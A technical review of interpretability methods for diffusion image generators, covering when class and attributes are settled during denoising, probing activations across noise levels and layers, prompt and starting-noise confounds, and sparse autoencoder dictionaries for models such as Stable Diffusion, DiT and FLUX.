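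The restarts took about four hours on one modest graphics card, for a model of tiny pictures. A large text-to-image generator would need its own set of restarts for every prompt, each much slower. An approximation that takes less compute is to record a classifier's log-odds between two classes for many noisy images, then find the noise level at which their distribution changes from one peak to two. Khilar found that this ranks the pairs of classes in nearly the same order as the restarts, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88, but gets the timing wrong. Measured this way, vehicles separate from animals at 5.8 times the noise level at which animals separate from one another. Mapping the log-odds onto a bounded scale moves the splits by a median factor of 4.5. The approximation is useful for choosing which pairs to study, but restarts are needed to measure when each pair separates.

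Most of the order comes from simple properties of the photographs. A Gaussian model that uses only each class's average image and pixel covariances predicts the splits with a correlation of 0.89. This agrees with the frequency argument, since classes that differ in average colour and layout should split early.

### Checking the timing against the training data

A researcher needs a standard to say that a model settles an outcome too early or too late. With a perfect network and a stochastic sampler, the committor of a noisy image exactly equals the probability of each class given that image under the training data, so this probability can serve as the standard. The two are equal because the sampler then runs the noising process backwards, so a half-finished image is related to the picture it becomes in the same way as a noised photograph is to its original.

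A deterministic sampler breaks that relation because it links the noise levels differently. Khilar checked this on an artificial problem with three Gaussian classes and an exact denoiser, where a fair comparison should give a ratio of 1. The stochastic sampler gave 1.00 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.07), and the deterministic one gave 1.36 (1.20 to 1.54). A researcher who used the deterministic sampler would have concluded that the class was decided at the wrong time because of an error in the denoiser, even though the denoiser was exact.

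Khilar compared generated and real images using the one-hump-to-two measurement. Its arbitrary scale doesn't distort the comparison because it affects both sides equally. To check whether the test could detect errors, Khilar introduced some by giving extra weight to the more typical photographs in each class while keeping the class sizes fixed. A distortion of just 0.027 nats per class moved the splits by a factor of 1.18. But distorting deer alone barely moved the average timing, and the main effect was a wider spread between pairs. A second statistic, which measures how lopsided each split is, barely changed until the distortion was about twenty times larger. The test also can't detect differences that don't affect class, such as those in texture or style.

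EDM passed after one correction. It generates some classes too often, which by itself shifts the splits, so Khilar first adjusted the real data to have the same class proportions. The timing then varied no more between pairs than it does between two halves of the real data. The splits came at noise levels about 11% higher than in the data, which Khilar has no explanation for. A class-conditional version of EDM, set to generate equal numbers of each class, matched the data without correction, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.92 to 1.18).

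The original DDPM model did not pass. Even against data with matching proportions, its splits came at 0.80 times the right noise level (0.66 to 0.93), or about 20% late. One would expect late splits if the model's classes were too broad and overlapped too much. Khilar ran DDPM by translating its noise levels rather than using its own sampler, but the translation errors were mostly around 0.2%, and in a separate test it took a mismatch of 10% to change the timing visibly.

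The evidence so far comes from two models and one small dataset. It is not yet known whether larger datasets with more levels of category behave the same way.

### Adding noise to a finished image

In the noise-and-denoise protocol, researchers add noise to any picture, real or generated, up to a chosen level, denoise it, and compare the result with the original. Unlike restarts, this requires neither a saved half-finished image nor a stochastic sampler. Li and Chen point out that it works with a deterministic sampler because the added noise supplies the randomness.

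They expect it to give lower thresholds than restarts, since the new noise can itself change a property. That may well be true for a single picture. But over many pictures, the two methods should give the same average if the stochastic sampler is perfect, by the argument about running the noising process backwards. A gap between the averages would point to an error in the network or the sampler.

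In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) applied the protocol to ImageNet with a 256 × 256 pixel model that receives no class label. For 10,000 photographs, they ran the original and the result through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and measured how similar the activations were at each layer. Similarity at the output, which reflects class, fell sharply when the noising ran for about half of its 1,000 steps. Similarity in the first layers, which respond to local detail, declined smoothly. After the drop, the ranking of layers by similarity reversed, and the first layers became the most similar.

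The pictures show the same thing. A leopard turns into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. With more noise, the leopard turns into a butterfly with the same colours and black spots. In another series, a car's headlights become the armrests of a sofa.

Sclocchi and colleagues say that this contradicts the DDPM paper's observation that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. The conflict may be smaller than it sounds, because "low-level" in their account means early in a classifier's hierarchy, while "large-scale" in the DDPM paper refers to size in the picture. A patch of orange or a pair of dark blobs can be both low-level and large-scale. Either way, an investigator can't assume that high-level features such as class always survive more noise than simple ones. An image too noisy to determine the class may still fix the colour and position of parts that end up in a different object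 after denoising.

The two-Gaussian model can't reproduce this, because its classes aren't made of parts that another class could reuse. Sclocchi and colleagues explain it with artificial data built as a tree. Random rules expand a class into large parts, each large part into smaller ones, and so on down to the visible symbols. They can calculate the best possible denoising of such data exactly. In deep trees, the chance of recovering the class drops abruptly at one noise level, while the chance of recovering the small parts falls gradually as noise increases.

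The tree model also predicts that distant parts of a picture should change together near the class transition, because a change high in the tree alters everything below it. The blocks that change together should be largest at the transition and smaller on both sides. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*. They divided ImageNet pictures into patches, measured how much each patch changed after noising and denoising, and computed how strongly the changes correlated across patches. They report qualitative agreement with the theory. The measurement needs no class labels, so it could be useful for properties that no classifier recognises.

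A badly chosen comparison can hide a window entirely. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, also ran the protocol and found that the average squared pixel error rose smoothly with noise, including at the point where the class changed. They denoised without a prompt, because a generator prompted with "leopard" would tend to draw a leopard whatever the noisy image contained.

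### Supplying the prompt for part of the run

Zhang and colleagues also tested when a prompt has to be present to take effect. They used DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes, with time running from t = 1 (noise) to t = 0 (clean). When they supplied the label "golden retriever" only between t = 0.7 and t = 0.2, the model generated a recognisable golden retriever. When they supplied it only outside that range, the result was much worse. They then supplied the label for just a tenth of the run and varied when that window began. A classifier made the fewest mistakes when the window began near t = 0.4, close to the class transition at about t = 0.5 in their noise-and-denoise test. Only the position of this minimum is informative, because error rates were high throughout with the label present so briefly.

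Zhang and colleagues measured how much the label changed the predicted score at each t. The difference was largest near t = 0.2, well after the label had had most of its effect on the image. They take this as a sign that DiT-XL uses the label when it is no longer needed. Part of the mismatch could come from the units. Converting a predicted clean image into a score involves dividing by the noise variance, so the same difference in the predicted image produces a larger score difference at low noise. In either case, a prompt doesn't necessarily change the image most at the step where it most changes the network's output.

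In both measurements, the window for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is close to t = 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that class is decided at higher t in stronger models, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and DiT-XL use different noise schedules. On DiT-XL's linear schedule, which comes from DDPM, t = 0.5 corresponds to a noise level of about 3.4. The rectified flow schedule of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium reaches that level at about t = 0.77, so the schedules account for part of the gap between the models regardless of their strength.

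They also limited each image token's attention to its neighbours, and DiT-XL then drew patches of small dogs that merged into one another. Restoring full attention helped most in a window centred near t = 0.4, about where the label mattered most. The class seems to be decided at the noise levels where distant parts of the image need to exchange information.

Sliding a window requires generating a new batch of images for each position. Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, propose a detector that works on a single run. At each step they nudge the noisy image in opposite directions and measure how much the direction of the sampler's next update changes. A large change suggests that the image is near a boundary between outcomes.

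One experiment on a CIFAR-10 DDPM used a classifier's gradient to push images towards "airplane", but only during the timesteps that the detector had picked out. Guiding 10 of the 250 steps produced an airplane in 24 of 25 samples. Guiding 11 steps in a comparison band produced an airplane in 1 of 25, no better than no guidance.

The result fits poorly with the restart experiments. The successful band, timesteps 30 to 70, corresponds to noise levels of about 0.1 to 0.2 on DDPM's schedule, and the comparison band to about 0.6 to 0.8. The class of Khilar's median image was already settled by the time noise had fallen to 1.1. DDPM runs late by only 20%, which is too little to explain a fivefold difference. Classifier guidance at such low noise can change pixels in ways that sway classifiers without redrawing the object, so timesteps 30 to 70 may be when class is easy to override rather than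 when it normally settles.

The detector is also less reliable on a large model. In 30 runs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its rank correlation with the effect of a disturbance had a magnitude of 0.89 when Sakamoto and Sakamoto measured the effect in pixels and 0.58 when they used LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. For one of the six prompts, the LPIPS correlation had the wrong sign. They also used the detector to time a change of prompt from a golden retriever in a meadow to an erupting volcano. The dog stayed and acquired lava-like elements, and when they reversed the prompts, the volcano stayed and acquired dog-like elements. These results would be expected if the subject was already decided when the prompt changed, but they come from only one pair of prompts and an eight-step sampler.

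### Tracking the remaining uncertainty

Handke and colleagues avoid both restarts and altered prompts. They estimate the class-conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the class that remains once the noisy image is known:

H = average over noisy images of −Σ γₖ log γₖ

where γₖ is the probability of class k given the noisy image. The entropy is high in pure noise and falls towards zero as the class becomes clear. Its rate of change is closely related to the feature information density of the previous section and, like it, peaks at intermediate noise.

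For each pair of classes, the rate depends on the product of the probability still assigned to the wrong class and the squared difference between the two classes' scores. In the two-Gaussian case, that product is large only inside the window, where r is neither large nor small.

A trained generator doesn't output γₖ, so Handke and colleagues estimate it step by step during each run. They start at even odds between two prompts. At every step, they compare how well the network predicts the next noisy image under each prompt and shift the odds towards the prompt that gives the better prediction. This needs little more computation than guided sampling, and no image classifier. However, errors accumulate, so if the network's predictions are slightly off under one prompt, the odds drift for reasons unrelated to the image. To compare one class with all the others, they also use the unprompted model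 to approximate the others, which works better the more classes there are.

On EDM2-XS, an ImageNet model, most classes had a single peak in a common range of noise levels. The peak for tiger sharks was broader and at higher noise, while the peak for paintbrushes was at much lower noise. A single window for "class" therefore averages over the windows for particular classes.

Handke and colleagues ran a finer test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing the prompt "A wooden chair" with the same prompt plus one attribute. The uncertainty fell early and fast for blue walls or a black-and-white picture, and later and more slowly for a window or a cat. Provisional pictures from the same runs showed the same order, with the wall colour already clear while the cat was still unrecognisable. These results show the coarse-to-fine order in a model that people use in practice, for attributes they might ask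 about. However, adding a word to a prompt can change more of the picture than the attribute it names.

The fall in entropy in these curves marks the noise level at which noisy images made with the word "cat" become distinguishable from those made without it. Unlike a committor, the curves don't show when a choice is made. The word was in the prompt from the first step, so a cat was likely all along.

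When Handke and colleagues applied guidance throughout the run on EDM2-XS, class information appeared at markedly higher noise levels. People normally use text-to-image generators with guidance on, so an investigator has to measure the window at the same guidance strength used to generate the images under study.

### From noise levels to activations

All of these procedures use only the images that enter the network and the predictions that leave it, so they can't identify which activations decide an outcome. Two networks that made identical predictions from entirely different activations would have identical windows. If the network were ideal, the committor under a stochastic sampler would depend only on the training data and the noise. EDM comes close to that ideal, so the noise levels that Khilar measured are largely a property of CIFAR-10.

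A window also doesn't show when the relevant activations first appear. A network could represent "probably a horse" well before the outcome is settled, or keep representing "horse" long after changing that activation stops affecting the outcome. The window does give the investigator a short list of noise levels at which to start recording, including some on either side of it for comparison.

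## Probing activations at each noise level

After choosing a short list of noise levels, an investigator can use probing to find out what the activations at those levels contain. To probe for a property at one layer and noise level, the investigator records the layer's activations for a few hundred images or more and labels each image for the property. The investigator then trains a small predictor to infer the labels from the activations, using some of the images, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for other layers and noise levels gives a grid of accuracies, which researchers usually plot as one curve per layer.

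The activations can come from photographs with fresh noise added or from generation runs. With photographs, the label describes an existing picture, and the noise is unrelated to that picture. In a generation run, the label describes the image the run eventually produces, and the investigator usually gets the label by running another vision model on that image.

In *Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models*, Franzese, Martini and colleagues (2024) recorded 162 sets of activations at each of 11 noise levels, which makes 1,782 combinations. The best probe score from so many combinations is bound to be partly luck, so an investigator needs to choose the layer and noise level using one set of images and report the accuracy on another.

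### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), an early and influential study of this kind, tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents the three-dimensional layout of a scene, despite being trained on flat images with no depth information. The researchers generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each, using a different prompt and starting noise for every image. They used one vision model, TRACER, to mark the most prominent object in each finished image and another, MiDaS, to estimate relative depth. They discarded images that were corrupted, offensive or lacked depth, as well as those where TRACER found no object, and used 246 of the remaining 617 for training and 371 for testing.

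They trained a separate linear probe for each of 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. A probe for the prominent object has two weights per channel and applies the same weights at every position, so it can't memorise where objects tend to be. They scored these probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area (1 is a perfect match), and the depth probes with root mean squared error, where lower is better.

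| What the probe read | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The same probes on a denoiser with random weights scored at best 0.30 and 0.95 at the last step, so the result depends on what the denoiser learned. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by step 5, when the noise level was still roughly 3, and the probe could outline the object as early as step 2. MiDaS, run on the decoded noisy latent grid, failed until step 11. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the grid is much noisier than the network's provisional clean estimate. Running MiDaS on that estimate would be a stricter test.

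Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg then checked whether the generator uses the information the probes decoded. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction and adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline. When they did this in the decoder's self-attention layers during the first five steps, the object in the finished picture usually moved. The median Dice score against the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unaltered pictures. Adjusting the activations for depth in a similar way during the first three steps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

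Changing the activations late in denoising didn't effectively move the object, although the probe was most accurate at those steps. By then the noisy image had fixed the object's position, and the network was presumably recomputing it from that image at each step. So the probe's high accuracy at a late step doesn't make that step a good place to intervene.

### Segmentation, matching and the cost of added noise

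Computer-vision researchers had meanwhile found diffusion activations useful for other tasks. Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) used them for semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg cite those results as evidence that a generator learns rich semantic representations. In 2023 Tang and colleagues introduced DIFT, which matches corresponding parts of different pictures, such as the left ears of two cats, by comparing activations. DIFT adds noise to a photograph up to timestep 261 and records activations from the U-Net's decoder.

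The need to add noise is odd, because noise removes information. In *CleanDIFT*, Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024) examined how noise affects the activations of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They fed the network pure noise and found that a rescaled copy of the resulting activations accounted for a substantial share of the variance in activations at timestep 261. Activations from the clean image didn't explain all of the remaining variance. Part of it depended on the timestep and appeared in neither the pure-noise nor the clean-image activations.

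They also found that the best amount of noise varies with the task. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, segmentation worked best at timestep 100 (a noise level of about 0.34), matching at 261 (about 0.72) and depth estimation at 299 (about 0.83). Because the probes and datasets differ as well as the properties, these values don't show when each property emerges during generation.

CleanDIFT removes the need to choose a timestep. Stracke and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the generator for 400 training steps, which took about half an hour on one graphics card. The copy takes the clean image as input and is trained so that small extra networks can predict the original's activations at any timestep from its activations. On SPair-71k, a benchmark of picture pairs with marked matching points, the share of points placed within 10% of the image size rose from 66.5% with DIFT to 68.3%. Depth-estimation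 error fell from 0.469 to 0.444. Giving the original network a clean image and a false timestep worked worse than adding the noise.

Features that work better for computer vision may be worse evidence about what the generator represents at a given noise level. CleanDIFT merges the noise levels that an investigator wants to compare, and its input is a clean image, which the generator never has in the middle of a run. DIFT has a milder form of the same problem because it averages activations over eight random draws of noise. Eight independent noisy copies of a picture at noise level 0.72 contain as much information about it as one copy at about 0.26, so a probe on the average can detect things that no single denoising step could.

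### Layers and noise levels in different architectures

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared layers, noise levels and architectures on photographs. They used an empty prompt unless they were testing the effect of text. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they studied the narrow middle of the U-Net and the decoder blocks after it. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's activations to see which pictures activated the same features, and separately trained a classifier on those activations.

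On pictures of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, the middle layer's features grouped animals in similar positions or poses. Features in the second decoder block often picked out one breed, and those in the third responded to textures such as grass. On Caltech-101, which contains very different objects such as ships and elephants, the middle layer separated the classes best, probably because rough shape is enough to tell such objects apart. The second decoder block responded more to style, such as sketches or white backgrounds. So the layer that best separates the classes depends on how similar the classes are.

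The classifier results for pet breeds were as follows, in per cent.

| Generator | Layer | Timestep 25 | Timestep 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Middle | 69.97 | 68.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second decoder block | 88.61 | 86.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Middle | 56.80 | 56.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Second decoder block | 84.74 | 81.77 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Middle | 61.16 | 54.08 |
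| DeepFloyd-IF | Second decoder block | 84.08 | 76.09 |
| DiT | Block 10 | 87.49 | 80.89 |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.61 | 83.02 |

The choice of layer matters far more than the choice between these two timesteps. Recording only the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would lose almost 19 percentage points. In DiT, however, the best features came from the middle of the stack. Its activations lacked the clear spatial maps found in the U-Net, and the researchers saw no features that grouped pictures by pose or composition.

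Probes identified breeds and aircraft models most accurately at timestep 25, a noise level of about 0.15 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For Caltech-101, timestep 200 worked best, at a noise level of about 0.57. This fits the coarse-to-fine order, since broad categories survive more noise than breeds do. DiT lost more accuracy than Stable Diffusion 1.5 between timesteps 25 and 200, but its noise level also rose more, from about 0.10 to 0.72, which makes the two architectures harder to compare.

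The classifier has four convolutional layers and about 40 million parameters, so it can do a good deal of the recognition itself. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information about breed, but not that the generator represents breeds in a simple form. Training the same classifier on the noisy latent grid and comparing accuracies would show how much the generator's activations contribute.

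The evidence from the sparse autoencoders is weaker than the example pictures suggest. Kim and colleagues took the ten pictures that most activated each feature, computed the standard deviation of their class numbers, and averaged the results over 1,000 features. A lower score is supposed to mean purer features. On the pet dataset, the second decoder block scored 8.59 and the middle layer 9.48. But with 37 breeds in the dataset, ten random pictures would score around 10, so many of the features must mix breeds. The measure also treats breeds with neighbouring numbers as similar, even if the animals look different. Caltech-101 gave a much clearer difference, from 9.35 in the middle layer to 25.61 in the third decoder block.

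### Why accuracy often peaks at intermediate noise

Many probing curves rise and then fall as noise increases. The peak is tempting to read as the moment when the generator forms the property, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, give a different explanation. In their simplified data, each class varies strongly along its own set of directions, with variance 1. Irrelevant detail, such as the background, varies weakly along the other directions, with variance δ². If the best denoiser knew the class, it would multiply the two parts by

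1/(1 + σ²) for the class directions, and δ²/(δ² + σ²) for the detail,

where σ is the noise level. Take δ = 0.2. At σ = 0.2, the denoiser keeps 96% of the class part and 50% of the detail. At σ = 1 it keeps 50% and 4%, so the class part now stands out far more. A probe benefits from this because the denoiser has removed most of what would distract it.

At still higher noise, the denoiser can no longer identify which class's directions to keep, so it spreads its weight over all the classes and the probe loses the signal. Probe accuracy therefore peaks where there is enough noise to discard irrelevant detail but not so much that it hides the class. This peak is a good place to extract a class label, but it doesn't show when the class was determined during generation, because information about the class begins to arrive earlier, at higher noise, and remains available later.

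The peak also depends on how the model was trained. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 4,096 CIFAR-10 pictures and probed it repeatedly during training. Accuracy peaked at intermediate noise while the model was producing new images. As the model began to memorise its training pictures, the peak faded and accuracy declined as noise increased.

Finding the peak normally requires labels. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, offer a way to find it without them. They make two or more altered, noisy copies of each picture and split the activations into a part the copies share and a part that varies between them. For each of d directions in the activations, λᵢ is the variance of the shared part divided by that of the varying part. Their measure, the invariant contamination ratio, is

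ICR = 1 / (1 + average of the λᵢ)

and it is low when the shared part dominates. The noise level with the lowest ICR was also the best for classification in an EDM model of CIFAR-10, another of CIFAR-100, and SiT-XL/2 on ImageNet. The alterations determine what counts as shared, however. If they include cropping, the measure treats an object's position as contamination, so it would be a poor guide to where position is readable.

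Sometimes a probe can read a property at about the same noise levels where the sampler settles it. Franzese and colleagues trained an unprompted generator on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes with known colours, shapes and sizes. They probed the model's activations on noisy pictures and also restarted a stochastic sampler from half-finished ones, much as in a committor experiment. Probe accuracy was high at about the noise levels where the restarts gave matching results. The colours of the floor and walls, which cover large areas, were among the first properties to settle. This is good evidence for a simple artificial dataset, in a setup where the prompt can't help the probe and the starting noise doesn't determine the result.

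### Reading the outcome from the starting noise

A run with a deterministic sampler has only one possible outcome. If a classifier gives the finished image the label Y, then, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Seeds to Semantics*, the uncertainty about Y given the noisy image xₜ is zero at every step:

H(Y | xₜ) = 0, so I(Y; xₜ) = H(Y).

A probing curve can therefore only show how easily a particular kind of probe extracts the label.

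To find out how easy that is, they generated 500,000 images for each of three small datasets and 170,000 faces with a generator trained on CelebA. The generators took no prompt. They then trained separate probes to predict the finished image's label from the raw noisy image, without the denoiser's activations. From the starting noise alone, the probes were 61% accurate on handwritten digits, 62% on pictures of clothing and 34% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 10% on each.

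Chen, Wei and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into ten groups by how confidently the classifier labelled the finished image. Probe accuracy from the starting noise was 47% in the most confident group and 18% in the least confident. Part of that difference comes from uncertain labels, since probe accuracy in the least confident group was only 41% even on the finished images.

They compared the generation runs with finished faces that had fresh noise added at matching levels. At the highest noise level, a probe for smiling scored 60.9% on the starting noise of the runs and 50.4% on the freshly noised faces, where chance is 50%. The gap grew to as much as 14.4 points before closing as the faces became clear. Two further controls support the explanation. With a stochastic sampler, accuracy from the starting noise of the digit runs fell to chance, between 9.8% and 10.2%. With shuffled labels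 on CIFAR-10, held-out accuracy was 10.0%, even though half of the probes fitted more than 95% of their training labels.

The network can make information about the outcome easier to read, but it can't add to what its inputs already contain. To measure the network's contribution, the investigator should train a capable probe directly on the noisy image or latent grid from the same runs. If that probe does as well at an early step as the one on activations, the early result may come entirely from the starting noise. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's autoencoder probe is only a partial version of this control, because it is a linear probe on one autoencoder layer and a convolutional network might find more in the same grid.

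Another useful check is to repeat the activation probe with a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise during sampling so that the starting noise no longer determines the final image. Neither control shows whether the generator is already using the information the probe detects. The same caution applies when Tinaz and colleagues predict layout from dictionary features at the first step.

The results on faces only partly support a coarse-to-fine order. In the most confident fifth of the runs, the probes reached 90% accuracy at a noise level of about 56 for black hair, 5.8 for smiling, 3.3 for male and 2.5 for an open mouth. Black hair and an open mouth fit the order, since hair colour is a coarse property and an open mouth a fine one. But "male" was the most robust to blurring of the seven attributes tested, so a coarse-to-fine order would put it before smiling, and it came after. In the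 second-least confident fifth, male and lipstick were the first to reach 90%, and black hair never did. The attributes also overlap. The classifier gave "male" and "wearing lipstick" opposite values in 93% of the faces, so a probe for lipstick could get most of its accuracy from cues to sex.

### Separating the image from the prompt

Prompts give a probe another shortcut. In Revelio, supplying a prompt inferred from each photograph raised accuracy on pet breeds from 88.7% to 91.0%. Accuracy on aircraft barely changed, perhaps because the prompts contained little information about the exact model of aeroplane. Kim and colleagues usually use an empty prompt, which removes this shortcut but means studying the network in a mode that people rarely use on its own. The prompts in CleanDIFT's matching tests named the animal or object, but this matters less because the name doesn't show where the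 left ear is.

The problem is larger in generation runs with many different prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset produce a dog 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that reads only the prompt will be right 90% of the time. If a probe on the activations scores 92%, nearly all of its accuracy could come from the prompt.

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to predict the finished image's quality score from early attention maps, which record how strongly each image position draws on each word. Its predictions correlated above 0.7 with the actual scores across SDXL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Scattered attention to a word often preceded a missing or distorted object. But long or unusual prompts may produce both scattered attention and poor images, whatever the starting noise, so a correlation across prompts can't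 show whether the probe detects something about the particular image or only the difficulty of the prompt. They also used the probe to choose among several starting noises for the same prompt, which is better evidence that it detects something about the particular image.

The detector in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts whether the objects named in the prompt will appear, using attention maps, the provisional picture and a text embedding of each object. Including the text is sensible for saving computation, but to count as evidence about the generator, the detector's accuracy must be compared with that of a baseline given only the text, since some objects may go missing more often than others.

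Researchers can easily build a prompt-only baseline by training the same kind of predictor on the text embedding alone, then report how far the activation probe exceeds it. For a stronger test, they can generate perhaps twenty images per prompt from different starting noises and check whether the probe can rank the images within each prompt. The prompts should be loose enough to allow more than one outcome, such as "an animal in a field". A probe that relies only on the text gives all twenty images the same score, so it can do no better than chance. Testing on prompts held out of training shows whether the probe works on new ones.

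Shuffled labels can help here too, if they are shuffled only among images with the same prompt. This breaks the link between each label and its particular image but preserves the link between label and prompt. If held-out accuracy stays nearly as high, the probe was relying on the prompt. Shuffling across the whole dataset breaks both links, so accuracy falls to chance whether the probe was relying on the prompt or the image.

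In image editors, investigators should also probe the activations for the user's input picture at each noise level. *DiTailed* (2026) decodes these activations and finds that in FLUX models they represent the original picture throughout denoising, while in Qwen-based editors they hold a prediction of the edited result even when the noise is near its maximum. A probe at an early step in a Qwen-based editor may therefore predict the output very well. Since most edits leave much of the picture unchanged, investigators should compare it with a probe given only the original picture and the instruction.

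## Training a sparse dictionary for one step or for all steps

With a sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, researchers train first and then work out what each feature responds to. In a diffusion model, the learned features depend on which denoising steps the training activations come from. Researchers have trained a separate dictionary for each step, one dictionary on a single step, and one on all steps together. These designs rest on different assumptions about whether a direction keeps its meaning as the noise decreases.

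### Which activations to train on

Each transformer block adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. A researcher can record either this total or the block's update, which is its output minus its input. The update better shows what one block does, because the total also contains the contributions of every earlier block. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse dictionaries on updates from SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that generates an image in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that take the prompt as input. The researchers disabled each block in turn and chose the four that affected the pictures most: down.2.1 in the shrinking half of the U-Net, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half.

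Each position in a block's 16 × 16 grid is a separate training example, so Surkov and colleagues got 384 million examples per block from 1.5 million prompts. The same encoder processes every position separately. Features can still depend on location because the activations contain information about it. A linear probe identified the row and column an activation came from with 96% to 99% accuracy. Some mid.0 features respond to a place in the frame, such as the image border, more than to any object.

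SDXL Turbo runs without guidance, so there is only one set of activations to record. Ordinary SDXL uses guidance, so a researcher who applies the dictionary there must choose whether to modify the prompted run, the unprompted run or both. Suppose adding a feature shifts a noise estimate by δ, and let w be the guidance scale. Adding the feature to both runs shifts the combined estimate by δ. Adding it to the prompted run alone shifts the estimate by wδ, and also subtracting it from the unprompted run shifts it by (2w − 1)δ. At w = 7.5, these shifts are 1, 7.5 and 14 times δ. Surkov and colleagues saw this pattern with a tiger-texture feature. It had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, even at double strength, and it worked best when they added it to the prompted run and subtracted it from the unprompted run.

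The researcher also chooses how many features may be active at once. Surkov and colleagues set this number, k, directly, and their 5,120-feature dictionary for down.2.1 explained 68% of the variance at k = 5 and 79% at k = 20. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, so the number can vary between positions.

Explained variance is a poor guide to how much of the picture a dictionary preserves. When Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's update with its k = 20 reconstruction, the picture changed about twice as much for down.2.1 as for up.0.1 (LPIPS distances of 0.22 and 0.11), even though the dictionary explained more of the variance in down.2.1 (79%) than in up.0.1 (74%). The unexplained 21% of the variance in down.2.1 evidently matters a great deal to the image.

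### Features that never activate

Training often leaves part of the dictionary unused. Surkov and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays at zero for 10 million training examples. To revive such features, they add a second term to the loss:

|h − ĥ|² + (1/32) |h − ĥ_dead|²

where ĥ_dead is a reconstruction from the 256 strongest dead features alone. Their dictionaries finished training with no dead features.

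The same remedy failed on FLUX. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the residual stream of FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of the model that can make an image in one step. More than 99% of the features died, with or without an extra loss of this kind, although the remaining features could explain over 60% of the variance. The features died because a few dozen directions hold most of the variance in this residual stream. A dictionary can greatly reduce its squared error by reproducing those directions, and representing anything else reduces the error very little.

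Shabalin and colleagues solved the problem by whitening the activations. They rotated the activations onto their main directions of variation, then normalized each direction to mean zero and variance one. Fewer than 30% of the features then died. But as Yeung and colleagues point out, the reconstruction loss determines what a dictionary represents, and after whitening, a direction that barely varies counts as much in that loss as the one that varies most. Some of those weak directions may hold subtle content and others only noise.

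*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 dictionaries trained on two one-step diffusion transformers and found, as with FLUX, that a dictionary can reconstruct well while using few of its features. So when a paper reports only explained variance, its dictionary may have many thousands of features but use only a few hundred.

### How features get their labels

Surkov and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe each feature in at most 15 words. They gave it five pictures that didn't activate the feature, nine that activated it increasingly strongly, and the five that activated it most, together with copies with the inactive regions masked. The labels were satisfactory only for the down.2.1 block, where they included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Indoor plants and greenery". Features in the other three blocks had effects too subtle to describe this way.

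They scored the labels with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Labels averaged 0.21 with pictures that activated the feature, against 0.12 with random pictures and 0.25 with pictures generated from the label itself. They also tested whether the labels predict activation, by taking the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each label and counting how often the feature activated anywhere in the resulting picture. It did so 60% of the time on average, against 6% for a random baseline. Some of the misses may be due to pictures that didn't match the prompt, but the labels seem to describe a feature's strongest examples better than they predict when it will activate.

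Shabalin and colleagues also automated the scoring, using one call to a vision-language model to write an explanation and another to judge whether it fitted each image. The sparse autoencoder scored about the same as ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary out of recorded activations. But when the researchers looked at the features, the autoencoder's tended to be objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA's were mostly colours, textures and regions. They warn that the scoring may reward simple properties such as colour.

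Xu and colleagues let users search the dictionary with a phrase, without written labels for its features. They use SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in one space, to embed the 64 image patches that most activate each feature, and then average the embeddings. A search for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses, so a second mode first subtracts the embedding of "dress". The search covers only features that activate in at least 64 different images, which excludes much of a dictionary in which many features rarely or never activate.

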